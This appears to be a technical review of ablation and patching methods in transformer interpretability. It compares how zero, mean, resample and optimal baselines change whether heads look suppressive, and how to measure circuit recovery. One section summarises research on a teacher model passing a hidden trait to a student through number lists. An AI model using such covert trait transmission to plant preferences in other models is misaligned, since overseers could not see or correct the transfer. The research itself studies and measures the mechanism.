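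Yet simple linear classifiers could predict the correct count from the activations at the end of the word more than 80% of the time. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models encode the count and that late components then suppress it. Part of their evidence comes from denoising. They changed the word, the letter or both, then restored one clean activation at a time. Their score is the logit of the clean prompt's correct count minus the average logit of the two most likely wrong counts. An activation's restoration is its effect on this score divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, the same normalization that Zhang and Nanda use. Datta and colleagues interpret a negative restoration as suppression of the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, one late attention head consistently had a restoration of around −10% to −15%.

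The experiments used only pairs of prompts where the clean score was above zero and exceeded the corrupted score by more than 0.5. The second condition keeps the gap between the scores positive, which preserves the sign of the effect, and prevents tiny gaps from inflating the result.

But together the two conditions select prompts on which the model already leans towards the correct count, even though it is usually wrong on this task. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answers 1, so the correct answer is probably 1 for many of its selected clean prompts. A head that seems suppressive on these prompts may not cause the errors on words that contain the letter two or three times.

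The negative sign also depends on the corrupted prompt. A head that raises the score by 2 on the clean prompt and by 3 on the corrupted one has a negative restoration, although it supports the correct count in both runs.

The way Datta and colleagues average their results can change the sign too. They weight each restoration value by its own size so that many near-zero values don't dilute a strong one:

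weighted average = Σ |s|·s / Σ |s|.

With nine values of +0.1 and one of −0.6, the ordinary average is +0.03. Weighting each value by its magnitude gives (0.09 − 0.36)/1.5 = −0.18, so a head that helps slightly nine times out of ten would appear suppressive.

Datta and colleagues say that patching isolates suppression less precisely than their other method, the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They measured the probability of the model's actual answer minus that of the correct answer and counted a rise in this gap as suppression. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention heads widened the gap by about 9 percentage points and its feed-forward layer by about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the suppression came from the final feed-forward layer, which widened the gap by about 7.5 points.

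This analysis used about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. On these prompts the gap must be positive at the output, because the model's answer is by definition the more likely of the two. If the gap starts near zero, some layer has to widen it. The results give evidence about where this happens, but they can't show whether the model suppresses correct counts in general. On a prompt that the model gets right, its answer is the correct answer, so the gap is zero.

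The gap can also widen without anything pushing the correct count down. A component that raised the logit of 1 on every prompt would widen the gap whenever the answer was 2 or 3, and would help whenever the answer was 1. Datta and colleagues describe the final layer as amplifying the model's default answer, which fits this simpler account. The account might also explain why patching showed only traces of suppression, since a constant push towards 1 is present in both the clean and the corrupted run and cancels. A researcher could distinguish the two accounts by measuring the final layer's effect on the logit of each count separately, on prompts covering all three answers, including those that the model gets right.

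## Experiments that compare zero, mean and resample ablation

If a component pushes towards one answer by a constant amount, replacing its activation with one from a similar prompt preserves that push, so it cancels out of the measured effect. Zero ablation removes the push along with everything else the component does. Several experiments have measured how much this difference matters in practice by holding the prompt and components fixed and changing only the replacement value.

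### Removing a circuit and keeping only the circuit

*Through the Looking Glass*, which Mark Oskin published in September 2026, covers eighteen language models, six that Oskin trained and twelve from other developers. Most of the ablations use one of Oskin's models, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small. This model's 46,080 components are smaller than usual, since each is either a single neuron or one of the 64 numbers that an attention head computes before projecting them into the residual stream.

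For each prediction, Oskin uses direct logit attribution to measure how much each component raises or lowers the predicted token's logit. The net is the sum of these contributions. At the median across the eighteen models, the negative contributions total seven times the net and the positive ones eight times. In the main model, the negative contributions total twenty times the net.

With so much cancellation, the apparent size of a circuit depends on whether one sums the effects with or without their signs. The 53 most positive components are enough to reach 90% of the net effect, but reaching 90% of the total absolute effect takes 23,971 components, about half of the model. Both counts are medians over the same 115 predictions.

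Oskin then either replaced the selected components or kept only them and replaced the rest. Each test used all three replacement values. The percentages come from the main model alone:

| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the selected components: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keep only the selected components: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The choice of replacement hardly affects the first test, probably because the method selects the components with the largest u·a on this prediction. Their average output, or their output on other text, will usually favour this token much less, so u·(a − b) is positive whichever b the researcher uses.

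The second test replaces the values of tens of thousands of components instead of a few dozen. Oskin thinks replacing them with zero makes the circuit look best. Zeroing removes the contributions that oppose the predicted token, so the circuit looks more capable than it is, and the token's logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

The arithmetic suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Suppose the net is 1, the negative total is 20 and the kept components supply 0.9. The remaining components then contribute +20.1 and −20, which sum to +0.1. Zeroing them removes about as much support as opposition, so it has little direct effect on the token's logit. The help must come from elsewhere, and one likely source is the loss of support for rival tokens. In six models that Oskin examined for this, a token that narrowly lost still had a net push 63% to 84% as large as the winner's.

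Resampling restores the large upward and downward totals but not their balance, because they now come from a different text. The other components again push the token up by about 20 points and down by about 20. If the upward total is just 5% lower than before, the token loses one point, which is more than the kept components add. Mean ablation also keeps most of both totals, because it keeps the u·μ term that zero ablation deletes. In the main model, this constant part of each component's output accounts for about three quarters of both the positive and the negative total.

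The 33% result therefore measures whether the circuit can produce the token when almost nothing else is active at that position, while the 3% result measures whether it can do so amid activity from an unrelated text.

Oskin also searched for small sets of components that reproduce a prediction when everything else at the position is set to zero. The median set had eight components, while eight random components did not reproduce the token in any of the 115 predictions. The search excluded the 12% of cases in which the token's own encoding was enough to give the right answer.

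To check whether these small sets depended on zeroing, Oskin instead replaced the removed components with the predictions of a fixed linear map, fitted on other text to predict each layer's output from its input. With a different search procedure, the median set had 18 components under this replacement and 16 under zeroing. Small sufficient sets therefore exist even when the other components at the position are not zeroed, though this is a gentler test than replacing them with activations from another text.

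### Whether the opposition is a rival circuit

Oskin thinks this large negative total comes mostly from upkeep, the work of carrying information between layers and keeping it organised, rather than from part of the network working against the answer. There is no reason to expect upkeep to favour the predicted token, so it raises and lowers that token's score by nearly equal amounts.

To test this, Oskin collected 100 pairs of positions for each of six models. The two positions in a pair end in the same four tokens, but the model confidently predicts X at one and Y at the other. If a circuit holds X down where Y wins, X should meet unusual opposition there. The test compared X with a competitor from the model's top fifty tokens and with a random token. It also zeroed the eight components that most opposed each token and recorded how far its logit rose. Results for four of the models:

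| Model | Negative/positive total: X | Competitor | Random token | Rise after removing eight: X | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The components suppressed X no more than they suppressed Y. Their net contribution to X stayed positive in at least 95% of pairs, and Y won because their contribution to it was larger. Oskin reached the same conclusions after removing the constant part of each component's output and ablating to the mean instead of zero.

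The last two columns show that a search for inhibitors can turn up strongly negative components for any token, because there are tens of thousands of signed contributions. In GPT-2 small, removing the eight most negative components raises X by 1.6 logits, but the same procedure raises the competitor by 1.8, so the rise in X alone does not establish a suppression mechanism.

This result is evidence against a general "not this token" circuit, but much weaker evidence against single specialised heads such as 10.7. Eight of Oskin's components are at most an eighth of a head. Copy suppression also requires the token to have appeared earlier in the text, and the pairs were not limited to such cases. If both X and the competitor had appeared earlier, the head would push both down and the comparison would not show the effect.

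### When later heads erase an earlier write

All of these totals rely on direct logit attribution, which can mislead when one component undoes another's work. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in a four-layer transformer. They tracked the output of head 0.2 through the residual stream with a projection ratio:

projection ratio = (r · h) / (h · h),

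where h is the head's output and r is the residual stream at a later point. The ratio is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if nothing remains in its direction.

On 300 samples of training text, the median ratio was about 1 after head 0.2 wrote its output, stayed there through the next layer, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of head 0.2's output. To check that this removal depended on head 0.2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the information those six heads could copy. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91.

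Direct logit attribution credits head 0.2 with its full output and counts the six later heads as opposing it. Across the model's top two predictions at each position, the correlation between head 0.2's contribution and that of the later heads was −0.70. On average, the later heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution. Removing head 0.2 would also remove this cancellation, so by this estimate the real loss would be about 39% of the attributed amount.

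One prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Under direct logit attribution, head 0.2 appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues gave the head unrelated texts as input, its attributed contribution stayed about the same. Its u·a is therefore close to its u·μ, so its direct contribution is supportive relative to zero but close to nothing relative to the mean. The six later heads can look suppressive on this prompt even though the output they are removing is unrelated to the prompt's content.

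This problem doesn't affect Oskin's net figure, because a write of +1 and an erasure of −0.9 correctly add up to 0.1. But the same pair adds 0.9 to the opposing total, even though neither component bears on the choice of token. Ranking components by contribution can also select the write and leave out its erasure.

Janiak and colleagues recommend checking direct logit attribution with activation patching, and Oskin combines it with ablation. In the main model, zeroing the top 4, 16 or 64 components lowers the predicted token's logit by only 42%, 50% or 47% of the sum of their contributions. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair. Erasure would also produce a shortfall, because the erasing heads would have less to erase, and these ablations can't distinguish between the two explanations. A single head in a four-layer model gives a concrete example of the upkeep that Oskin describes,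 but it doesn't show how much of the opposition in larger models is erasure.

Ablating several components at once can also complicate the sign of an effect, because it changes the length of the residual stream and therefore the final rescaling, which can shift every logit together. Oskin therefore prefers the margin, which is the token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. In GPT-2 small, the change in the raw logit and the change in the margin typically had opposite signs in 39% of cases. The same zero ablation could therefore make a set of components look supportive by one score and suppressive by the other.

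### The least damaging constant

Zero and the mean are both constants that researchers choose in advance. The optimal ablation of Li and Janson instead uses whichever constant does the least damage. Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, and M(x, a) its output when the component's activation is a. The loss L measures how far one output is from another. Then

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

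Δ = E[L(M(X, a*), M(X))],

where E is the average over the inputs of the task. The search for a* starts at the mean and follows the gradient of the loss. Because a* is the same for every input, it carries no information about any particular one.

No other replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower average loss. Zero and the mean can't, because both are among the constants the search covered. Resample ablation draws a different value each time, but its expected loss is an average of the losses those values give, and an average can't be lower than the minimum.

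This guarantee makes it possible to measure spoofing. Spoofing is the harm a replacement does by inserting misleading information, for example by creating a combination of activations that did not occur in training. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the same information about the input, so any loss beyond Δ must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small in the indirect object task. They also ranked the components by counterfactual patching, with random distinct names in place of the original ones:

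| Method | Δ as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component in this task, spoofing by the replacement value therefore accounts for at least 89% of the loss under zero ablation, 67% under mean ablation and 82% under resample ablation. These are lower bounds because even the best constant may cause a little spoofing. Zero ablation also produces the component ranking least similar to that of counterfactual patching.

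Optimal ablation, as Li and Janson define it, can't show that a component is suppressive, because the loss compares the ablated model's output with the intact model's. For a loss such as KL divergence, the intact model scores exactly zero, so ablation can only increase the loss or leave it unchanged. A head that suppresses the right answer therefore gets a positive importance, just like a head that promotes it.

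Li and Janson mention an alternative loss that compares the output with the correct answer. The effect is then the ablated model's loss minus the intact model's, and it can be negative. If zero or mean ablation improves the model, the best constant must improve it at least as much.

But a negative effect of this kind would be weak evidence of suppression. Suppose a component outputs zero on every input, and the model underestimates how often "True" is the correct answer. Replacing the component's output with a constant that pushes towards "True" would reduce the average loss, so the component would appear suppressive even though it does nothing. Mean ablation would correctly give it an effect of zero.

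### Scaling every head towards zero

Ablating heads one at a time tests each head with all the others intact. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) adjusts all the heads together. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the head unchanged and 0 is zero ablation. It freezes the model's weights and fits the gates to maximize the probability of the correct text.

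Many heads make no difference to the task, so their gates could settle anywhere. Nam and colleagues therefore continue from the first fit in two ways, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0. The two results determine the label:

| Label | Gate under pressure towards 1 | Gate under pressure towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
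| Irrelevant | High | Low |

They fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three kinds of task, using ten random seeds each time. Within a fitted model, the labels predicted the effects of switching heads on and off. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, removing interfering heads made it more probable, and removing irrelevant heads changed little.

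The labels were much less stable from one seed to the next. The ranges below cover the four models:

| Task | Interfering in every seed | Interfering in at least one | Facilitating in every seed | Facilitating in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0–0.2% | 51.3–59.2% | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 0–0.6% | 22.2–55.7% | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 0.1–1.3% | 13.8–47.2% | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

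At most 1.3% of heads interfered in every seed, while 14% to 59% did so in at least one. Nam and colleagues conclude that the same head can help or interfere depending on which other heads are active. In the indirect object circuit, for example, the effect of head 10.7 became positive once Wang and colleagues had knocked out the name movers. A fixed label such as "inhibitory head" leaves out this dependence, so it should at least come with a description of what the rest of the network was doing.

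The percentages may somewhat overstate the instability. If every head had an independent 8.6% chance of an interfering label in each run, 59% would get that label at least once in ten runs and practically none would get it every time. The "every seed" column also excludes even a head that interferes in nine runs out of ten. Even so, 18% to 38% of heads were facilitating in every seed in mathematics. Some roles are therefore stable, though facilitating labels are also more common in mathematics in any single run.

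These labels also don't translate directly into ordinary ablation effects. A gate's value depends on the other gates, many of which may be near zero, so a head that interferes in the gated model may do no harm in the intact one. A gate also scales the head towards zero, shrinking its constant output along with its response to the input, so "interfering" here always means relative to a zero baseline.

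### Where the baselines agree

In other experiments, replacing zero ablation with mean ablation changed the results very little. Michael Li and Nishant Subramani repeated the main tests of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with mean ablation, on five models and six tasks. Their circuits consist of components that recur across many examples of a task. They removed each task's circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on that task and on the other five, which gave 180 combinations of model, circuit and task. They took the mean over corrupted prompts for the task being tested.

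For circuits of attention heads and feed-forward layers, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 with both methods of finding the circuit. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with one method and 0.80 with the other. These correlations rose to between 0.91 and 0.98 when the neurons had to recur in more of the examples.

The largest differences were in neuron circuits from two Llama models. Li and Subramani took the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit, subtracted the accuracy lost by ablating a random set of the same number of neurons, and divided by the model's original accuracy. Switching from zero to mean ablation reduced this figure from 0.48 to 0.39 in one model and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other, but ablating the circuit still lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set.

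Small effects were less robust. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also reports a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is ablated. At the level of heads and feed-forward layers, the paper reports ten average gaps, one for each model and search method. Three of them changed sign between zero and mean ablation. In Qwen3-4B, for example, the gap went from −1.0 to +3.5 percentage points. All three gaps are small, so the sign changes don't undermine the paper's conclusion that these circuits are not very specific. But in these three cases, a researcher interested in the sign would have reached opposite conclusions depending on the ablation method.

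The high correlations therefore don't show that the methods agree on which components are inhibitors. Removing a large set of important components does a lot of damage with either replacement, just as removing Oskin's selected components broke the prediction under all three. A correlation is also unaffected by a constant difference between two methods. If mean ablation always gave an effect 2 points higher than zero ablation, the correlation would be perfect, but every zero-ablation effect between −2 and 0 would become positive under mean ablation.

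### Swapping against deleting

*Beyond Importance* is about a different disagreement, between deleting a component's output and replacing it with output from another prompt. The replacement comes from one of the ten prompts most similar in their original score and in how much each layer contributes to it. For either intervention,

sensitivity = average of (original score − patched score)² / (2 × variance of the original scores).

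In factual recall, GPT-2 small's first feed-forward layer is 2.31 times as sensitive to swapping as to zeroing, a difference of 0.103. Swapping typically changes the score by about 0.6 standard deviations, and zeroing by about 0.4. On the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model correctly predicts "Yahoo". Swapping in the layer's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moves "Yahoo" from first place to 95th.

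In further swaps, the sensitivity of the first feed-forward layer was 0.081 when the two prompts differed only in subject and 0.172 when they differed only in the kind of fact requested, compared with 0.214 when they differed in both. These results suggest that the layer responds mainly to the kind of fact requested. The attention heads of layer 9 responded mainly to the subject.

The first feed-forward layer ranks first of 24 groups of components by the difference between swapping and zeroing, but between 9th and 13th by three standard measures of importance, including zero ablation. The methods sometimes agree. On the indirect object task, direct logit attribution and a gradient-based measure also place the attention heads of layer 9 near the top. Zeroing the late feed-forward layers during factual recall is about as disruptive as swapping them, or more so.

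None of this shows whether the components are supportive or suppressive, because the formula squares every change and so counts an effect of −2 the same as an effect of +2. To find the sign, a researcher would have to average the changes without squaring them and report the swaps and deletions separately.

### Two versions of zero

Two researchers who both use zero ablation may still measure different things. Zeroing a GPT-2 head's whole output removes the head's learned constant, but zeroing only the information it averages leaves that constant in place. Oskin zeroes a head only at the position where the model makes its prediction, which leaves the head's output at earlier tokens intact. Zeroing the head at every position also changes what later heads can read from those tokens, so the same head could be suppressive in one version and supportive in the other. A paper that reports a negative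 effect under zero ablation should therefore state which numbers it set to zero and at which positions.

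## Experiments that remove opposing groups of heads separately and together

A group of heads can have a small joint effect because its heads do little, or because some raise the score about as much as others lower it. To tell which, a researcher can label each head positive or negative by whether it raises or lowers the score, then remove the positive heads alone, the negative heads alone, and both groups together. Han-yu Wang (not the Wang who led the indirect object study) ran this experiment in June 2026 on the number-labelling prompts described earlier.

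The heads were candidates for a function vector, which is an activation built from the average outputs of selected heads. Inserting the vector into a prompt makes the model do a particular task, such as giving antonyms, even when the prompt contains no antonyms. Wang found that many of the candidate heads push the model away from the correct answer.

### Giving each head a sign

A typical prompt is "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,", which the model continues with "A" or "B". The digits run from 0 to 7. In the hierarchical task, the hidden rule tests whether the first digit is above 3, the second is above 3, the sum is above 7 or the two digits are equal. In the modular task, it tests whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Wang ran both tasks on Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, for six settings in total.

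The score, which Wang calls the readout, is the correct label's log-probability minus the other label's. This equals the logit difference.

Wang first used direct logit attribution on 192 prompts to shortlist 20 to 30 heads in each setting. The next step used 200 pairs of prompts that ended in the same query but demonstrated different rules. Wang took a head's direct contribution to the logits from the clean prompt, put it into the corrupted run, and divided the change by the gap between the two runs:

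d = average of (patched readout − corrupted readout) / (clean readout − corrupted readout).

Heads with a statistically reliable d of at least 5% are *writers*, and those at −5% or below are *cancellers*. A constant push towards "A" gives a d of zero. The six settings produced 54 writer and 27 canceller assignments, with some heads counted once for each task.

The average covers only the 96 to 121 of the 200 pairs that had a gap above 0.5. The signs therefore come from pairs in which the change of rule clearly moved the model in the right direction.

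### Removing each group and both

Wang then kept the assignments fixed and ablated whole groups of heads on 500 new prompts per setting. Each result is a shift, the ablated readout minus the intact one, so a negative shift is a positive effect in the convention used so far.

| Setting | Writers, zero | Cancellers, zero | Both, zero | Writers, mean | Cancellers, mean | Both, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
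| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | −0.34 | +0.29 | −0.17 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | −0.44 | +0.28 | −0.34 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | −0.37 | +0.22 | −0.24 |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | −0.31 | +0.13 | −0.23 |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | −0.40 | +0.26 | −0.25 |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | −0.35 | +0.09 | −0.26 |

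The signs of the single-head effects correctly predicted the direction of every group's shift with both replacement values. Since the prompts were new, this is good evidence that the two groups differ.

The first row shows the clearest cancellation. Zeroing the eight writers lowers the readout by 0.25, zeroing the six cancellers raises it by 0.29, and zeroing all 14 leaves the average unchanged. A researcher who had only the joint result might conclude that these heads don't matter.

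Under mean ablation, removing all 14 heads lowers the readout by 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.27), so the group is supportive on balance. About half of the difference from zero ablation comes from the writers, whose shift is −0.34 instead of −0.25. The rest comes from interaction between the groups. The two separate mean-ablation shifts add up to −0.05, so removing both groups together lowers the readout more than the sum predicts. Under zero ablation, the joint shift is within 0.09 of the sum in every setting, but under mean ablation it differs from the sum by as much as 0.17.

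The paired prompts provide a third baseline. As percentages of the gap between the two prompts, the published d values for the same 14 heads sum to +137% for the writers and −59% for the cancellers, a net of +78%, so the groups are far from cancelling. This measure covers only direct contributions on selected pairs, so it may not match the ablations. Still, the same set of heads is strongly supportive, mildly supportive or neutral depending on the comparison.

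Removing both groups together shifts the readout by 0.00 on average, but the changes on individual prompts are large. The confidence interval for the average runs from −0.07 to +0.07, which for 500 prompts implies a standard deviation of about 0.8. On a typical prompt, removing both groups changes the readout by more than the average change from removing either group alone.

A small group effect can also arise when later heads compensate. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) noised the name movers and the backup name movers of GPT-2 small as separate groups. The effect was 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups. When they held samples of later heads at their original values, which limited compensation, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. Removing the two sides separately, as Wang did, therefore reveals opposition inside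 a group but doesn't measure what each side would contribute if the rest of the network didn't change.

### Accuracy and the mean readout

Wang also counted correct answers. Zeroing the cancellers increased accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, which Wang takes as evidence that suppression has a real cost. The full results are harder to interpret:

| Setting | Intact | Writers, zero | Writers, mean | Cancellers, zero | Cancellers, mean | Both, zero | Both, mean |
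|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 54.6% | 49.4% | 49.2% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | 57.6% | 41.6% | 43.0% | 60.0% | 61.8% | 45.6% | 59.2% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 60.8% | 53.6% | 56.2% | 65.4% | 62.8% | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Modular, 410M | 55.6% | 54.8% | 59.6% | 59.0% | 58.4% | 64.0% | 66.6% |
| Modular, 1B | 54.6% | 31.2% | 63.4% | 58.2% | 56.4% | 38.6% | 67.4% |
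| Modular, 1.4B | 56.2% | 55.6% | 63.0% | 59.8% | 56.0% | 50.4% | 64.4% |

For the modular task at 1B, zeroing the writers lowers accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%, while replacing them with their mean raises it to 63.4%. The mean readout falls by 0.99 with zeroing and by 0.40 with mean replacement.

Accuracy and the mean readout can move in opposite directions because accuracy depends only on whether each readout is above zero. Suppose three prompts have readouts of +4, −0.5 and −0.5. The mean is +1 and one answer is right. If an ablation changes the readouts to +1, +0.2 and +0.2, the mean falls to about +0.5 and all three answers are right.

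That explains how the two scores can differ, but not why the replacement value changes accuracy so much. The imbalance in the task's labels may be the reason. If Wang drew the digits and rules uniformly, the sum is divisible by the chosen number in only 29% of modular prompts. A model that ignored the examples would score 71% by always giving the more common label and 29% by always giving the rarer one. For the hierarchical task, the figures are 61% and 39%. No intact model in any setting scores higher than a model that always gives the more common label.

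With its writers zeroed, the 1B model scores 31.2%, close to the 29% it would get by always giving the rarer label. With the writers set to their mean output, it scores 63.4%, closer to the 71% it would get by always giving the common label. The earlier formula supports reading this as a constant push towards the common label. The difference between the zero and mean effects, 0.99 − 0.40 = 0.59, is the average contribution of the writers' mean output to the correct label. A constant push would average out on a balanced set, but with a 71/29 split, a push of size m towards the common label contributes 0.71m − 0.29m, or about 0.41m, so m is roughly 1.4.

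Zero ablation would remove this push, while mean ablation would keep it. The estimate is rough because it leaves out how later components change in response. Counting how often the model outputs each label after each ablation would test the estimate.

This reading would also explain the last column. In all six settings, mean-ablating both groups raises accuracy even though it lowers the mean readout. If accuracy partly measures how often a model falls back on the more common label, it is weak evidence about which heads help the model follow the rule. The accuracy gains from removing cancellers would be weak evidence for the same reason. The largest gain, at 410M, brings accuracy to 61.4%, about what a model would score by always giving the more common label.

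The cancellers' shifts under mean ablation are stronger evidence of suppression, because in the linear case a constant push towards one label can't produce them. But whether heads count as supportive depends on both the score and the baseline. At 1B, the modular writers are supportive by mean readout under both the zero and mean baselines. By accuracy, they are supportive under the zero baseline but suppressive under the mean baseline.

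### The same heads on other tasks

Wang also examined which parts of the prompt the cancellers use. In 20 of the 27 assignments, the examples and the query contributed more to the head's output along the answer direction than the formatting did. Among the 410M model's cancellers, head 11.4 has the most negative average direct contribution, −0.216 on the hierarchical task. When Wang kept this head's attention weights but shuffled the information at the positions it attends to, the contribution shrank to −0.040. On the modular task, the same change reduced it from −0.215 to −0.103. Much of this head's suppression therefore depends on the content of the prompt, unlike the constant push described above.

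The groups kept their opposing signs when Wang transferred them from one rule task to the other. The third test used prompts with four word pairs, either antonyms or countries and their capitals, and measured only the logit of the correct answer. Zeroing the 410M model's hierarchical cancellers raised the logit of the correct capital but lowered that of the correct antonym by 1.56. These heads therefore suppress the answer in their original task but support it in the antonym task, where their effect is about five times as large.

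The modular cancellers had almost no effect on antonyms (a shift of +0.03). All three modular cancellers at this size also belong to the hierarchical group, so the reversal must depend on the other three hierarchical cancellers (10.8, 13.1 and 19.15), either alone or in combination with the shared heads. Zeroing 11.4 by itself lowered the antonym logit by only 0.07, so a group's role can change with little contribution from its most prominent head.

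Wang points out that the score changed along with the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the task. Zeroing six heads at once could also have shifted every logit together. Measuring the antonym against a plausible wrong answer would show how much of the 1.56 is specific to the right word.

Ranking heads by the size of their effect mixes the two roles unpredictably. For each setting, Wang listed the 20 heads with the largest absolute effects under mean ablation and checked how many of the writers and cancellers appeared:

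| Task, all three models | Writers in the top 20 | Cancellers in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 1 of 27 | 9 of 14 |
| Modular | 16 of 27 | 1 of 13 |

If a researcher took the top 20 as "the heads that do the task", most of those heads would be neither writers nor cancellers. The rest would be mostly cancellers in the first case and mostly writers in the second. The ranking includes the reactions of later components, while the roles are based on direct effects, so self-repair may explain some of the missing heads.

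It is unclear how far these findings generalise, because the rule tasks are synthetic, the largest model has 1.4 billion parameters, and none of the models performs the tasks well. A canceller in these models opposes an answer that the model has only weakly inferred. In a model that reliably infers the rule, such heads might be rarer, or might do something useful such as limiting overconfidence. The label instability in *Causal Head Gating* also suggests that a head's role could change depending on which other heads are active.

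### Heads that suppress a hidden trait

In *A balloon effect* (November 2026), Kim and Choi identified suppressing heads in larger models and a very different setting. They study how one model passes a trait to another through data that contains no mention of it. For example, they tell a "teacher" model that it loves ravens and ask it to continue a list of numbers. A student model trained on enough such lists can acquire a preference for ravens.

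While the teacher writes numbers, the instruction also raises the logit of the trait's name, even though the name doesn't belong in the list. Kim and Choi measure this rise on the same text against a neutral teacher, which is told only to be a helpful assistant. They then replace selected heads' outputs with the neutral teacher's at the same positions and report how much of the rise remains.

Four late heads in each model work against the rise:

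| Heads replaced | Share of the rise that remains |
|---|---|
| Suppressing heads, Qwen3-4B | 111–127% |
| Suppressing heads, Llama-3.2-3B | 103–110% |
| Random heads | 94–106% |

A value of 127% means that the heads had been subtracting an amount equal to 27% of the intact model's rise. The Qwen result is clearly outside the range for random heads, but the Llama range overlaps with the random-head range, so the evidence for Llama is weaker.

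These heads read information about the trait that earlier components have stored at the positions of the question. At most 2% of their effect comes from the trait word itself, so they don't fit copy suppression, the rule that describes head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. The heads that promote the name read the same stored information and write it with the opposite sign.

The effect of the stored information can change sign with the format of the teacher's output. In Qwen, when the teacher writes numbers, patching the question positions at layer 19 reduces the name's rise to 46% of its unpatched size. When the teacher writes strings of symbols, the same kind of patch increases the rise to between 124% and 148%, so in that format the stored information suppresses the name.

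Kim and Choi also compared replacement values. Replacing a head's output with its mean left 86–94% of the effect, replacing it with its value on other text left 57–83%, and replacing it with the neutral teacher's value on the same text left 38–72%. A head's apparent contribution was several times larger with the same-text value than with the mean. They prefer the same-text value because the way late layers use a head's output depends on the rest of the text. With this choice, "suppressing" is also defined relative to a neutral instruction on the same text.

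### Recovery above 100%

Patching the suppressing heads is equivalent to testing a circuit that contains everything except those heads. Such a circuit can recover more than the whole behaviour. The usual measure, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopt for a benchmark of circuit-finding methods, is

recovery = (circuit score − empty score) / (full score − empty score),

where the empty score comes from a run with every component replaced. If effects add, the numerator is the sum of the effects of the components in the circuit, and the denominator is the sum over all components. Then

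recovery = 1 − (sum of omitted effects / sum of all effects).

With a positive denominator, recovery is above 1 exactly when the omitted effects have a negative sum. Wang's 14 heads for the hierarchical task at 410M provide realistic numbers. Suppose that they were the whole network and that their d values added:

| Circuit | Sum of d | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Three strongest writers (15.5, 11.2, 17.11) | 81.7 | 105% |
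| The same three plus the strongest canceller (11.4) | 59.6 | 76% |
| The same three plus the next writer (16.13) | 100.0 | 128% |
| All eight writers | 136.8 | 175% |
| All 14 heads | 78.1 | 100% |

Three heads alone appear to account for the entire score, and the eight writers appear to account for much more than that. Only the full set, which includes the six cancellers, accounts for the actual score.

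Real circuits can also overshoot, with recovery above 1. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a median recovery of 0.95, with a range of 0.53 to 1.25, for circuits tested without retraining. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a set of 189 heads that performs better alone than the intact model because the omitted late heads, on balance, "act as brakes". This held under both resample and mean ablation, so it doesn't depend on which of those two baselines is used.

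An overshoot can have another cause. When Kim and Choi kept a 128-component circuit in Llama and replaced the rest, the rise in the trait's name reached 143% of its original size. They trace this to replacing only part of the stored information about the trait, which left a mixture that later components amplified. Replacing all the stored information removed the overshoot. The additive formula fails here, and recovery above 100% doesn't show that the omitted components were inhibitors.

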